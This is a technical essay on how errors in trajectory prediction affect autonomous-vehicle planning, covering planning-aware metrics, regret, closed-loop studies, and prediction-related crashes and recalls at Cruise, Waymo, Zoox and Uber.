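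A contingency planner prepares a separate continuation for each mode but gives them all the same first moments, so that it can postpone the decision. In the example, it might ease off the accelerator, which costs 0.5 if the pedestrian stays and 5 if they step out and the vehicle has to stop. With the wrong forecast of 0.01, easing off has an expected cost of 0.545 and is the best option. It is also the best option at the true probability of 0.10, so the forecast error does not change the planner's choice. The planner would keep its speed only if the forecast probability fell below about 0.005.

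### Half a second late

A forecast can also be correct but come too late. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) and a pedestrian is about to step into its path 30 metres ahead. If computation and brake response take 0.5 seconds, the vehicle covers 7.5 metres before it starts to slow. Braking at 6 m/s² then takes another $15^2/(2\times 6)=18.75$ metres. The vehicle stops after 26.25 metres, 3.75 metres short of the pedestrian.

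If the predictor at first forecasts that the pedestrian will stay on the pavement and corrects itself 0.5 seconds later, the vehicle covers another 7.5 metres at full speed. Only 15 metres are left for braking, and it reaches the pedestrian at

$$\sqrt{15^2-2\times 6\times 15}\approx 6.7\ \text{m/s},$$

or about 24 km/h. The impact speed rises quickly with the delay.

| Correct forecast arrives late by | Speed on reaching the pedestrian |
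|---|---|
| 0.25 s | 0 m/s |
| 0.3 s | 3.0 m/s |
| 0.5 s | 6.7 m/s |
| 1.0 s | 11.6 m/s |
| 1.5 s | 15 m/s (no braking) |

A predictor that makes ten forecasts a second would have made only five wrong ones in that half-second, too few to change the average error much over a 15-second scene with 150 forecasts.

### Which errors change the plan

The most dangerous error is to forecast a clear path for the ego vehicle when another agent will be in it. *Not All Errors Are Made Equal* (Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy, 2024) describes a simulated case in which the predictor wrongly predicted that a stopped truck would pull away. The ego vehicle, behind the truck, started to change lanes and collided.

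The opposite error is a false entry, in which the predictor wrongly forecasts that an agent will enter the autonomous vehicle's path. Ivanovic and Pavone (2021), in *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation*, give the example of a driver about to turn right next to an autonomous vehicle. Two forecasts of the turn are equally far from the driver's actual path, but one swings towards the autonomous vehicle and makes it take evasive action.

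False entries are usually less harmful, but a vehicle that often yields to threats that aren't there makes little progress. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* found that systems that gained safety by making less progress ranked well in open-loop tests, then lost points in closed loop for driving slowly and running out of time. Across its eight systems, the open-loop score for progress had a rank correlation of 0.83 with closed-loop performance, compared with only 0.45 for the collision-avoidance score. These scores rate the systems' own plans, so they show the effect of caution in general rather than of false forecasts.

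A forecast can also have the right path but the wrong confidence. Suppose the planner keeps out of the region that should contain a pedestrian 95 per cent of the time. If the predicted spread is 0.5 metres in each direction, that region is a circle with a radius of 1.22 metres. If the forecast is centred correctly but the true spread is 1 metre, the pedestrian will be inside the circle only 53 per cent of the time.

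Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues tested this with a planner that uses the predicted spread in both its costs and its safety limits. On scenes from real pedestrian recordings, the planner succeeded more often when the spread was well calibrated, but a lower average displacement error did not necessarily help. In one scene, the better-calibrated predictor produced larger danger zones, and the planner took a longer route to its goal without a collision. Small improvements in calibration made no noticeable difference, which is expected if a planner changes its choice only when a forecast crosses a threshold.

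Forecasts that keep switching between possible futures can also make driving jerky. Bouzidi and colleagues measured how far the forecast for a given future moment moved from one time step to the next, divided by the agent's speed. Autobot, a small transformer, scored 5.46, compared with 2.61 for MotionTransformer (lower is steadier). Driving was also much worse with Autobot when the planner used only the most probable mode. The researchers suggest that Autobot's modes had nearly equal probabilities, so the top one kept changing and the planner had to keep starting again, which made the driving jerky. Autobot's disadvantage was much smaller with a contingency planner, which doesn't depend on a single mode.

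Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, found only a weak link between the steadiness of predictions and driving performance. That evidence is thin, because half of the eight predictors they tested in driving produced a single path and so could not switch between modes. The evidence for a stronger link is also thin, because it comes largely from Autobot and a smaller version of it.

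Finally, a forecast can ignore how others will react to the ego vehicle. Suppose the vehicle has to merge into a dense line of traffic, and the predictor forecasts that every car will keep its present speed and gap. No gap in the forecast is large enough, so the planner waits at the end of the slip road, even though some drivers would let the vehicle in once it signalled and moved towards the lane. A predictor that overestimates the ego vehicle's influence can do more harm, because the planner then pulls out in front of a car that does not slow down.

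### Weighting errors by their effect on the plan

Ivanovic and Pavone proposed a way to make the standard scores reflect these differences. They start with a planning cost $c$, similar to the cost that a planner minimises. The size of its gradient with respect to agent $a$'s forecast positions, $g_a$, is the plan's sensitivity to that agent. They then weight each agent's error by a function $f$ of this sensitivity:

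$$\text{PI-Metric}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal A|}\sum_{a\in\mathcal A} f(a,g)\cdot\text{Metric}_a ,$$

where $\mathcal A$ is the set of agents and the metric can be ADE, FDE or another score. An alternative is to run a planner with the forecast and again with the recorded future, and compare the two plans. Ivanovic and Pavone avoid this because the result would depend on the planner and could favour predictors whose output format happens to suit it.

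In a simulated head-on encounter, they compared two forecasts with the same ADE of 0.075. The sensitivity was 0.90 for the one that veered into the ego vehicle's path, 0.21 for the one that veered away and 0.57 for the true path. They used the weight

$$f=1+\max(0,\;g_{\text{forecast}}-g_{\text{true}}),$$

which is 1.33 for the first forecast and 1 for the second. The weighted errors are therefore about 0.100 and 0.075.

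This weight adds a penalty only when the forecast is more threatening than the true path. A forecast that misses a real threat has a lower sensitivity than the true path, so its weight stays at 1. In the pedestrian example, the weight would add a penalty to the error with a cost of at most 2, but not to the one whose cost can reach 98. A weight based on the absolute difference in sensitivity would add a penalty to both.

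Ivanovic and Pavone learned the cost function from human driving in 128 real traffic scenes from nuScenes. When they minimised this cost without any forecasts, the largest error in the resulting path, averaged over scenes, was 0.63 metres in one direction and 0.70 in the other. When they included the true future positions of other agents, these averages fell to 0.59 and 0.66 metres. Forecasts therefore made little difference to the best path most of the time, which helps explain why forecast error averaged over all agents is a poor guide to driving.

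The sensitivities were also high for agents a person would expect to matter, such as pedestrians about to cross or a car merging. Distance was a poor substitute, because the nearest agents were often people on the pavement who had no effect on the plan. When the researchers grouped the errors of the Trajectron++ predictor by sensitivity, its most likely forecasts were most accurate for the vehicles that most affected the plan.

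### Measuring regret after a drive

Nakamura and colleagues measure the harm from wrong forecasts after the event, by comparing what the vehicle did with the best thing it could have done given how everyone else moved. In its usual form, with $R$ as the planner's reward, $\hat a$ as the plan the vehicle carried out and $h$ as the recorded behaviour of the other agents, regret is

$$\text{Reg}=\max_a R(a,h)-R(\hat a,h).$$

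The difficulty is that reward differences aren't comparable between scenes. The lane change behind the stopped truck had a regret of 11.4, and an aggressive swerve at an intersection had 11.7, although the first ended in a collision. The researchers therefore converted the rewards of all candidate plans into probabilities, as predictors do with mode scores, and took the difference between those:

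$$\text{Reg}=\max_a P(a\mid h)-P(\hat a\mid h),\qquad P(a\mid h)=\frac{e^{R(a,h)}}{\sum_b e^{R(b,h)}}.$$

On this scale the truck scene scored 0.56 and the intersection 0.34.

The conversion to probabilities also makes the measure give the lowest scores to the collisions that would have been easiest to avoid. If there were ten equally good ways to avoid a collision, each would have a probability of about 0.1, so a plan that hit someone would have a regret of at most 0.1 at that moment.

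The researchers compared regret with average displacement error (ADE) in 96 simulated scenes of 20 seconds each, starting from nuScenes recordings. The 20 scenes with the highest ADE and the 20 with the highest regret overlapped by only 35 per cent. In one scene that only ADE picked out, the predictor kept wrongly predicting that a distant car would change lanes, which made no difference to the ego vehicle.

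They then retrained part of the predictor on different selections from 76 of the scenes and tested it on the remaining 20. The table shows the results for the three test scenes that had high regret, averaged over three training runs. Lower figures are better.

| Scenes used for retraining | Collision cost | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.83 | 0.034 |
| 20 with the lowest regret | 7.49 | 0.019 |
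| 20 at random | 7.21 | 0.016 |
| 20 with the highest regret | 3.76 | 0.016 |
| All 76 | 1.18 | 0.013 |

Retraining on the 20 high-regret scenes cut the collision cost by 65 per cent, about twice as much as retraining on random scenes. Regret fell just as much with random scenes, and the test covered only three scenes. Still, the result suggests that engineers with limited time should start with the errors that changed the vehicle's behaviour.

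The method also assumes that the planner makes the best possible use of the information it has. If the planner chose badly even with perfect forecasts, the regret would be high and an engineer could wrongly blame the predictor.

### Whether better forecasts bring better driving

Tran and colleagues tested whether predictors with lower error on a dataset also lead to better driving. They trained ten predictors, from constant velocity to neural networks, on 59,944 scenes from a driving simulator called SUMMIT. Two were too slow to use in a moving vehicle, so the team tested the other eight in the simulator with two planners, using 50 scenes per predictor in each experiment. The simpler planner, RVO, treats each forecast as certain, while the other, DESPOT, allows for uncertainty and for other agents' reactions. The driving score averaged safety, speed and comfort. Because DESPOT rarely caused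 real collisions, the team measured safety by how often the vehicle came within a metre of another agent.

ADE on the recorded dataset had no significant relationship with the driving score. With DESPOT, the car tended to drive better when the predictor had larger errors, though this could have been chance. ADE measured during the simulated drives tracked the driving score much more closely. The researchers call the difference between the two settings the dynamics gap. It arises because each predictor changes how the car drives in the simulator, and other agents respond to that driving.

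Tran and colleagues attribute 77.0 per cent of the mismatch to the dynamics gap with RVO and 70.3 per cent with DESPOT. By the same method, allowing for several forecast paths instead of one accounts for 70 per cent of the mismatch with RVO. The two RVO figures add up to more than 100 per cent, so they aren't shares of a whole. Bad driving could also cause some of the forecast error measured during the drive, because a vehicle that brakes erratically makes the traffic around it harder to forecast.

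Computation speed also mattered. In one experiment, the researchers ran the simulator in real time, then slowed it to give the planner about 30 times as long to compute.

| Predictor | Time per forecast | Driving score, real time | Driving score, slowed simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.001 s | 0.753 | 0.761 |
| LSTM | 0.010 s | 0.644 | 0.766 |
| LaneGCN | 0.024 s | 0.637 | 0.742 |
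| Nearest-neighbour lookup | 0.224 s | 0.526 | 0.692 |

When DESPOT had to plan in real time, it drove best with the constant-velocity rule. With more time, it drove slightly better with the LSTM network than with that rule. DESPOT calls the predictor many times for each decision, so a slow predictor leaves it with a worse plan. RVO makes only one prediction per step, and its results didn't depend on the predictor's speed in this way.

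Da, Isele and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, reached a similar conclusion on a larger scale, testing three neural predictors with the same planner on 9,059 nuScenes scenarios. Lower ADE went with slightly worse driving (correlations between −0.34 and −0.40), but they calculated these correlations across scenes for one predictor at a time, not across predictors. In fast traffic, forecasts miss by more metres and the ego vehicle also makes better progress, which may account for much of the pattern. The correlation between ADE and collisions was close to zero (0.02 to 0.12).

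Da and colleagues propose a score that rewards a wide spread of forecasts in critical scenes and accuracy in simple ones. A separate network estimates how critical each scene is. The combined score correlated positively but weakly with driving performance for all three predictors, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.27. Spread alone was unreliable, with a correlation of 0.61 for Autobot and −0.59 for the other two.

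Bouzidi and colleagues went further in separating the predictor's contribution from the planner's by also giving each planner perfect forecasts, taken from the recording. They chose 50 nuPlan scenes in which the ego vehicle and another agent would reach the same point within three seconds of each other. The table gives the average driving score, from 0 to 1, and the share of scenes with a collision.

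| Predictor | Most-probable-mode planner: score | Collisions | Contingency planner: score | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect forecasts | 0.746 | 12% | 0.881 | 2% |
| MotionTransformer | 0.697 | 12% | 0.818 | 8% |
| MotionTransformer, 86% fewer parameters | 0.697 | 16% | 0.850 | 2% |
| Wayformer | 0.654 | 14% | 0.837 | 6% |
| Autobot | 0.585 | 14% | 0.790 | 8% |
| Simple motion rules | 0.697 | 18% | 0.748 | 4% |

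The ego vehicle still collided in 6 of the 50 scenes when the simpler planner was given perfect forecasts. Replacing the planner raised the score by 0.121, compared with 0.049 for replacing MotionTransformer with perfect forecasts. With the simpler planner, the simple motion rules did as well as MotionTransformer, although their forecasts were much less accurate.

A single collision changes these rates by 2 percentage points, so the differences between individual predictors mean little. Some collisions may also have happened because the other agents replayed their recorded movements and couldn't avoid the ego vehicle. The difference between the planners is more reliable, because the contingency planner scored higher with every predictor. With that planner, driving scores held steady until the average error in a scene exceeded about 1.3 metres.

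Improving accuracy does seem to matter when the initial forecasts are poor. Mozaffari, Alipour Sormoli and colleagues (2023), in *Trajectory Prediction with Observations of Variable-Length for Motion Planning*, compared a transformer with the constant-velocity rule for vehicles merging onto German motorways. The transformer's error five seconds ahead was 1.75 metres, compared with 2.82 metres for the rule. They fed both sets of forecasts, and the true paths, to the same planner for 97 merging vehicles, each planned over five seconds.

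The safety measure was the inverse of the average time to collision, so a lower value is safer. It was 9.15 per cent lower with the transformer than with constant velocity, meaning the average time to collision rose from about 4.9 to 5.4 seconds. When other vehicles were within 3 metres of the planned path, the measure was 19.18 per cent lower. Jerk fell by 19.78 per cent in those close encounters but by only 1 per cent overall.

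Perfect forecasts would have barely improved the overall safety figure, which was 18.55 with the transformer and 18.54 with the true paths (both multiplied by 100). There was slightly more room for improvement in close encounters, where the figures were 12.09 with the transformer and 11.71 with the true paths. The study measured the risk of planned paths against recorded traffic, not actual collisions, and its predictor treated each vehicle's future as independent of the others. Together with the nuPlan results, it suggests that replacing a crude predictor with a reasonable one can make driving safer, but that reducing the average error further soon brings little benefit.

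### Plans that looked human and still crashed

Closeness to a recorded path can be a misleading measure of safety, even when the path is the ego vehicle's own. Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization*, ran VaVAM, an end-to-end model, in a photorealistic simulator. In episodes that ended in a collision, its plans were a median of 1.2 metres from the human driver's path, compared with 2.0 metres in the episodes it completed. These were plans for the ego vehicle, not forecasts of other agents, but both kinds of model learn from the same kind of data, and developers score them with the same distance measures.

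Many of the faults occurred in the middle of the plans. The researchers checked each planned position for overlap with another agent and found it at 1.2 per cent of the first positions, 8.2 per cent of those 2.5 seconds ahead and 3.5 per cent of the final ones. Points where the plans required physically extreme acceleration, turning or jerk also clustered in the middle. A distance score can miss such faults because it measures each position separately.

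They then added a step that keeps the end of each plan fixed and smooths the positions before it. For VaVAM, this changed the average distance from the human path by 3 centimetres and raised the closed-loop score from 23.1 to 39.6 out of 100. For UniAD, another end-to-end model, the score rose from 27.8 to 37.3, even though the smoothed plans were slightly further from the human path. A change of a few centimetres can therefore matter a great deal if it affects whether the controller can follow the plan.

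The smoothing step doesn't explain why plans in collision episodes were closer to the human path. One possibility is that collisions happened more often in dense, slow traffic, where a plan can't stray far in a few seconds.

### Tracing a slowdown through a transparent planner

If the planner minimises an explicit cost, an engineer can work out which part of the cost caused a manoeuvre. *Interpreting and Improving Optimal Control Problems with Directional Corrections* (Barron and Zhang, 2025) presents a method for this, developed at Apple. The engineer states how the plan should have been different, for example faster at a certain moment, and the method calculates whether each part of the cost pushes the plan in that direction or against it.

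Let $a$ be the desired change, $\nabla\ell_r$ the gradient of cost component $r$ with respect to the vehicle's commands, $w_r$ the component's weight, and $F$ a matrix that converts a small change in the commands into the resulting change in the whole plan. The consistency score is

$$cs_r=\bigl\langle a,\,-w_r F\,\nabla\ell_r\bigr\rangle .$$

A positive score means that the component favours the desired change, and a negative score means that the component opposes it. Because $F$ includes the vehicle's dynamics, the score can link a slowdown at one second to an obstacle that the plan reaches four seconds later.

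The component with the largest cost may not be the one that most influences the manoeuvre, because a component's influence depends on the gradient of its cost. Suppose a planner penalises following too closely with a cost of $\tfrac12\cdot1000\,x^2$, where $x$ is how many metres the gap falls short, and driving below the desired speed with $\tfrac12\cdot10\,y^2$, where $y$ is the shortfall in metres per second. If $x$ is 0.001 and $y$ is 0.1, the costs are 0.0005 and 0.05. The speed cost is a hundred times larger, but the gradients, $1000x$ and $10y$, are both 1, so the two components push equally hard in opposite directions.

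Barron and Zhang tested the method on a simulated case of a wrong forecast. The ego vehicle followed a vehicle driving at a steady 10 m/s. For ten planning cycles, they made the predictor forecast that the vehicle ahead would brake at 1 m/s². The ego vehicle slowed down, although the vehicle ahead had kept its speed.

The engineer's correction was that the ego vehicle should have gone faster. The method identified the headway cost, which keeps a time gap to the vehicle ahead, as the main cause. It flagged this cost from the first cycle with a wrong forecast to the last. The headway cost stayed below 0.001, one to two orders of magnitude smaller than the speed-related costs, so a search for the largest cost would have missed it.

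The analysis shows that the planner slowed the vehicle because the gap was forecast to shrink, but not that the forecast was wrong. Barron and Zhang point out that the method would have led to similar conclusions if the vehicle ahead really had braked. To tell the two cases apart, an engineer has to compare the forecast with what happened next. Rerunning the planner with the recorded path in place of the forecast would then confirm that the error caused the slowdown.

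The engineer still doesn't know why the predictor forecast braking. The cause might be an error in the tracked speed, a car further ahead or a pattern in the training data. To find out, the engineer needs the attribution methods, scene edits and probes that researchers apply to the predictor, all of which have limitations. The transparent planner lets the engineer check what passes between the two modules, which narrows the search from the whole system to one forecast for one agent during one second.

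### When one network forecasts and plans

This checkpoint relies on the planner getting all its information about other agents' futures through the forecast. Training prediction and planning together often gives the planner other routes to that information, to an extent that depends on the design.

Some systems, such as DiffStack and DIPP, keep an explicit planner but learn its cost weights from data (Guo, Feng and colleagues, 2024, *Rethinking Closed-loop Planning Framework for Imitation-based Model Integrating Prediction and Planning*). Because these planners are differentiable, the training signal from a bad plan can pass back through the planner and change the predictor. An engineer can still read and replace the forecasts, but the forecasts may no longer be the predictor's best estimates of what other agents will do.

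In the pedestrian example, suppose that the cost of hitting the pedestrian is mistakenly set to 10 instead of 100. The planner then brakes only when the forecast probability exceeds 0.2. The true probability is 0.10, and the human drivers in the recordings brake. Joint training can make the planner brake too, either by raising the collision cost or by pushing the forecast above 0.2. In the second case, the vehicle brakes correctly only because the forecast is more than double the true probability. If an engineer corrected the forecast, the vehicle would no longer brake for the pedestrian.

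A loss on the plan alone would also not keep the forecasts calibrated. With the original costs, the planner brakes whether the forecast probability is 0.03 or 0.90, so the loss is the same. Developers usually keep a separate loss on the forecasts for this reason, and the relative weight of the two losses determines how far the forecasts can drift from calibration.

In other systems, the forecasts are partly a by-product. Guo and colleagues note that forecasting nearby agents as an extra task can help a network learn to plan from less data, because both tasks draw on the same internal features. UniAD makes a final adjustment that moves its planned path away from the areas it forecasts others will occupy. Replacing that forecast would test the final adjustment but not the rest of the plan, which comes from features that no one can read directly. If the plan stayed the same, an engineer couldn't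 conclude that the network had ignored the other agents.

Guo and colleagues' own network forecasts the surrounding vehicles and plans for the ego vehicle one step at a time, and each step depends on the earlier steps of all of them. It proposes several plans with a confidence $p_k$ for each, and then lowers the confidence of any plan that would come too close to a collision:

$$\hat p_k=p_k-\alpha\,\mathbb 1\bigl[\min_i\tau_{i,k}<\tau_0\bigr].$$

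Here $\tau_{i,k}$ is the time to collision between plan $k$ and the most confident forecast for vehicle $i$, $\tau_0$ is a threshold, and $\alpha$ is a fixed penalty. A person can check this last step by hand, but not the original confidences, which already reflect the network's predictions of what the other vehicles will do.

The same network can also forecast how other vehicles will move if the ego vehicle follows a given plan. Guo and colleagues use these conditional forecasts to monitor the plan while the vehicle carries it out. Conditional forecasts address the merging problem because they can show a car making room. They are also harder to check, because each one applies only if the ego vehicle carries out a particular plan. If the vehicle does something else, the recording can't show whether the forecast was right.

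Conditional forecasts can also reverse cause and effect. Suppose that in the training data a driver slows down and the ego vehicle then merges into the gap. A network that receives the whole ego plan may learn that cars slow down whenever the plan contains a merge. It would then forecast that a car will start to make room before its driver could have seen any sign of the manoeuvre. Guo and colleagues cite earlier work in which this information leak improved accuracy scores but risked forecasting impossible reactions. In their network, each forecast step depends only on the earlier steps of the ego plan. This prevents reactions to movements that haven't happened yet, but the network could still overestimate how readily other drivers give way.

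Nakamura and colleagues took joint modelling furthest. They used a single network to generate the paths of a small wheeled robot and a walking person who crossed paths, with no explicit cost and no separate predictor. They could still calculate regret from the probability the network assigned to the robot's path, given the path the person actually took. Regret was 0.078 when the forecast was right, 0.053 when the forecast was wrong but the robot still reached its goal, and 0.307 when a wrong forecast led the robot to collide with the person.

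Regret therefore still identifies the harmful error in a jointly trained system, at least in these three runs. But it scores the robot's behaviour as a whole, and no forecast passes from one module to another where an engineer could inspect or replace it. The same parameters produce the forecast of the person and the robot's own path, so retraining the network to correct the forecast may also change how the robot drives when the forecast was already right.

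## Collisions that companies attributed to prediction

Between 2023 and 2025, three operators of driverless cars, Cruise, Waymo and Zoox, each told the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) that a wrong forecast had led to a collision. They did so in Part 573 reports, which manufacturers file to notify NHTSA of a recall. For a driverless fleet, a recall usually means a software update. The three companies controlled all the affected cars and had installed new software before filing. The reports are the companies' own accounts and are only a few pages long, but few other public documents link a prediction error to a real crash.

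### The bus that hid its own front half

On 23 March 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, then General Motors' self-driving company, hit the back of a San Francisco city bus that had two sections connected by a flexible joint. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the car had detected both sections as the bus pulled out of a stop ahead of it. As the bus moved into the car's lane, its rear section hid the front one, and then the bus slowed down. The software still predicted that the hidden front section was moving forward and that the rear would follow, so the car started to brake too late.

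Cruise gave a fuller account on its website in *Why we do AV recalls*. The car had already seen the front section and recognised that the bus could bend, so the software forecast the bus as two connected parts, with the rear following the predicted path of the front. The car therefore reacted to the forecast for the front section, which it could no longer see, although the slowing rear section was in full view.

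The impact speed was about 10 mph, or 4.5 metres per second. If the bus was standing still and the car was braking at 6 m/s², the car needed another 1.7 metres to stop. A car travelling at 9 metres per second covers that distance in about 0.2 seconds, so a small delay in correcting the forecast could have been enough to cause the collision.

Cruise traced the fault to a software release of 12 January 2023, ten weeks before the crash. It updated all its cars on 25 March, two days after the crash, and submitted the form on 3 April. The recall covered 300 driving systems, and Cruise reported no other collisions from the same fault. Cruise did not describe how it identified the release. Engineers can find the release that introduced a fault by replaying the recorded scene through successive versions of the software, without knowing why the newer version fails.

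### Two cars and one towed pickup

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle. The truck was driving straight along the shared center turn lane, and the pickup stuck out into the travel lane to the truck's right. A Waymo car approaching from behind in that lane hit the pickup with its front left side. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes both contacts as having low relative speeds and causing no injuries.

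Waymo attributed the collisions to a wrong forecast of the towed pickup's motion. In a statement that Autonomous Vehicle International quoted, the company blamed a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the pickup and the tow truck. It did not say what the software had forecast.

A vehicle's orientation could cause such an error. Suppose a predictor assumes that vehicles travel in the direction of their long axis, the tow truck is moving at 10 metres per second, and the pickup is at an angle of 20 degrees to the road. The predictor would place the pickup $30\sin 20^\circ\approx 10$ metres to one side after three seconds, when it would still be in the lane. A planner that received this forecast would treat the lane as clear. Waymo's predictor may have failed in some other way, but the example shows what can happen when a vehicle's orientation differs from its direction of travel, since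 the two almost always agree in ordinary traffic.

The second collision shows that an error can repeat across a fleet. Waymo called such a combination of vehicles exceptionally rare, but any Waymo car that came up behind this one could make the same mistake. Two human drivers in the same position would be less likely to both make it. Waymo's form does not mention an alert to the rest of the fleet in the minutes between the two contacts.

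Waymo began installing new software on 20 December, nine days after the collisions, and finished on 12 January 2024. It submitted the recall form on 16 February, after five discussions with NHTSA. The recall covered 444 driving systems.

### The car that stopped at the driveway

On 8 April 2025, an unoccupied robotaxi belonging to Zoox, an Amazon subsidiary, collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas, injuring no one. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes the situation in which the fault occurs. A vehicle edges out of a driveway at a right angle to the robotaxi's lane, then stops. When the robotaxi is travelling above 40 mph, it may make "an inaccurately confident prediction" that the other vehicle will continue into its lane, plan its path around that prediction, and be unable to respond in time.

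A false entry like this one usually makes a planner too cautious, but Zoox did not say what the robotaxi did instead of simply slowing down. One possible explanation is that a planner that treats the other car's continued movement as certain steers towards the space the car is predicted to leave, which never opens up if the car stops. A planner that gave some weight to the chance of a stop would be less likely to steer there.

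Zoox paused all its driverless operations after the crash. Two days later, after simulations and analysis, it concluded that the problem occurred only above 40 mph, and it resumed service on slower roads. On 11 April it "confirmed the root cause" and began testing an update, which it installed on 16 and 17 April. On 1 May it submitted its form, which covered 270 vehicles.

Zoox's wording doesn't make clear whether the speed threshold applies to the wrong forecast or only to the collision. With a half-second delay and braking at 6 m/s², a car needs about 16 metres to stop from 25 mph and about 36 metres from 40 mph. A slower robotaxi might have made the same wrong forecast and still stopped in time. In that case, the restriction to slower roads would have prevented crashes but left the prediction fault in place until the update.

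### What the companies explained

| | Cruise | Waymo | Zoox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 23 March 2023 | 11 December 2023, two cars | 8 April 2025 |
| Wrong forecast | The bus keeps moving | Not specified | The other car enters the lane |
| What the ego vehicle did | Braked too late | Hit the pickup from behind | Did not respond in time; manoeuvre not specified |
| All cars updated | 2 days later | 32 days later | 9 days later |
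| Entry for the cause | Not reported | Not reported | Repeats the description of the defect |

Part 573 reports have a separate field for the cause of a defect. Cruise's and Waymo's forms list it as "NR" (not reported), and Cruise's own version, *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), has no such field. Zoox filled in the field, but only repeated that the vehicle may make an inaccurately confident prediction above 40 mph. It never stated the root cause that it had confirmed. Cruise presented its filing as a way to be transparent with the public, as did Zoox in a blog post quoted in James's *Zoox issues software recall following Las Vegas incident* (2025).

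These accounts only partly explain the crashes. Cruise's car braked late because its software linked the visible rear of the bus to the hidden front and forecast that the bus would keep moving. But Cruise didn't explain why the forecast for the hidden front outweighed the sight of the rear slowing down. The other two companies explained less, and none of the three described what its software update changed.

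The forms also don't show whether the predictors were neural networks. Waymo has published several learned predictors, so its cars may well have used one. Cruise's explanation could describe either a learned model or a hand-written rule for jointed vehicles. Hand-written rules also fail in scenes their authors didn't foresee, so the rarity of the scenes is not evidence of a neural network.

The recalls therefore don't prove that a predictor's opacity caused any of these crashes. Stronger evidence would be a company's admission that its engineers missed the fault in testing, or couldn't find it afterwards, because they couldn't interpret the network. The quick repairs don't show whether the engineers understood the faults, because they could have removed a failure without understanding it, for example by adding similar scenes to the training data or by making the planner keep further away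 from buses.

### The rule behind the Uber crash

Investigators explained an earlier prediction failure much more fully. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash using the car's recorded data.

Uber's software forecast an object's path from its label and its past positions. It used the label to assign the object a likely goal. For example, it generally expected an object labelled as a vehicle to continue along its lane. The investigators found that whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's past positions. It assigned no goal to an object labelled "other", so it treated the object as stationary. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, though it could forecast a crossing from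 their speed if it kept labelling them as pedestrians.

The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never labelled her as a pedestrian.

| Time before impact | Label | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Moving along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and moving along the left lane |
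| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Moving along the left lane |
| 1.5 s | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's lane and path |

Judging from the lane widths, the woman crossed the road at about 1.7 metres per second. Even the constant-velocity rule should have forecast her path into the car's lane. Uber's software could not do this reliably because it kept discarding the positions that showed she was moving sideways.

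A correct forecast 2.5 seconds before the crash would have left the car enough room to stop. The system could brake at up to 7 m/s² and increase its braking by up to 5 m/s² each second, so it needed about 42 metres to stop from 45 mph. The car was about 48 metres from the point of impact at that moment, but the software forecast that the "bicycle" would stay in the left lane. One second later, the car was only about 28 metres away. When the software did forecast a collision, it delayed braking for one second, as its designers had intended, to avoid reacting to false alarms. The car hit the woman at about 39 mph.

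The NTSB also found that Uber's poor safety culture contributed to the crash. The operator was supposed to watch the road, but she was looking down for most of the six seconds before the crash while her phone streamed a television show.

NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* gives no reason why the woman's label kept changing. Uber's fix did not require knowing the reason, because the changed software kept an object's past positions whatever its label. Uber then ran the recorded sensor data through a version from September 2018. This version labelled the woman correctly about 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, forecast that she would cross, and began braking more than 4 seconds before impact. Because it also contained other changes and recognised her as a pedestrian, the simulation doesn't show how much keeping the past positions alone would have helped.

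A learned predictor could have produced the same wrong forecasts, and the recorded data would have looked the same. Engineers could have shown that the forecast depended on the label by editing it, but they would have needed many such tests to infer a rule that Uber's engineers could state for every object. Uber's readable rule didn't prevent the crash that killed the woman, but it made the fault easier to find and repair afterwards.

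### Other recalls

In an earlier recall report, filed in 2022, Cruise described a forecast that was wrong but understandable. One of its cars was turning left across oncoming traffic while another vehicle approached in a lane reserved for buses and right turns, going about 40 mph where the limit was 25. The software predicted that the vehicle would turn right into the Cruise car's path, so the Cruise car braked in the intersection. The other vehicle instead left its lane, went straight and hit the rear of the Cruise car. Cruise counted one such incident in more than 123,560 driverless turns of this kind.

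The lane suggested a right turn, but the vehicle's speed made one less likely. Under the friction limit that Bahari and colleagues used, a car can take a corner with a 10-metre radius at no more than about 19 mph, so the driver would have had to brake hard first. A predictor that relied mainly on the lane would have expected the turn, but one that gave more weight to speed might not have.

Zoox's March 2025 recall concerned unnecessary braking. In one crash in San Francisco in April 2024, a motorcyclist riding between lanes came up quickly behind a Zoox test car and moved across behind it. According to Zoox, the software "incorrectly anticipated a collision" and braked hard, and the motorcycle ran into the car. NHTSA counted four collisions that Zoox vehicles had contributed to, all with vulnerable road users such as motorcyclists, and three of them caused injuries. Zoox did not say whether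 the fault was in its predictor or in a separate collision check.

Avride's recall of August 2026 is a borderline case. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026) describes the investigation that the agency had opened into the company in May. The agency had reports of 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, all with a human operator in the driver's seat and one with an alleged minor injury. Videos showed Avride's cars changing lanes into other vehicles, failing to slow for vehicles ahead and hitting stationary objects.

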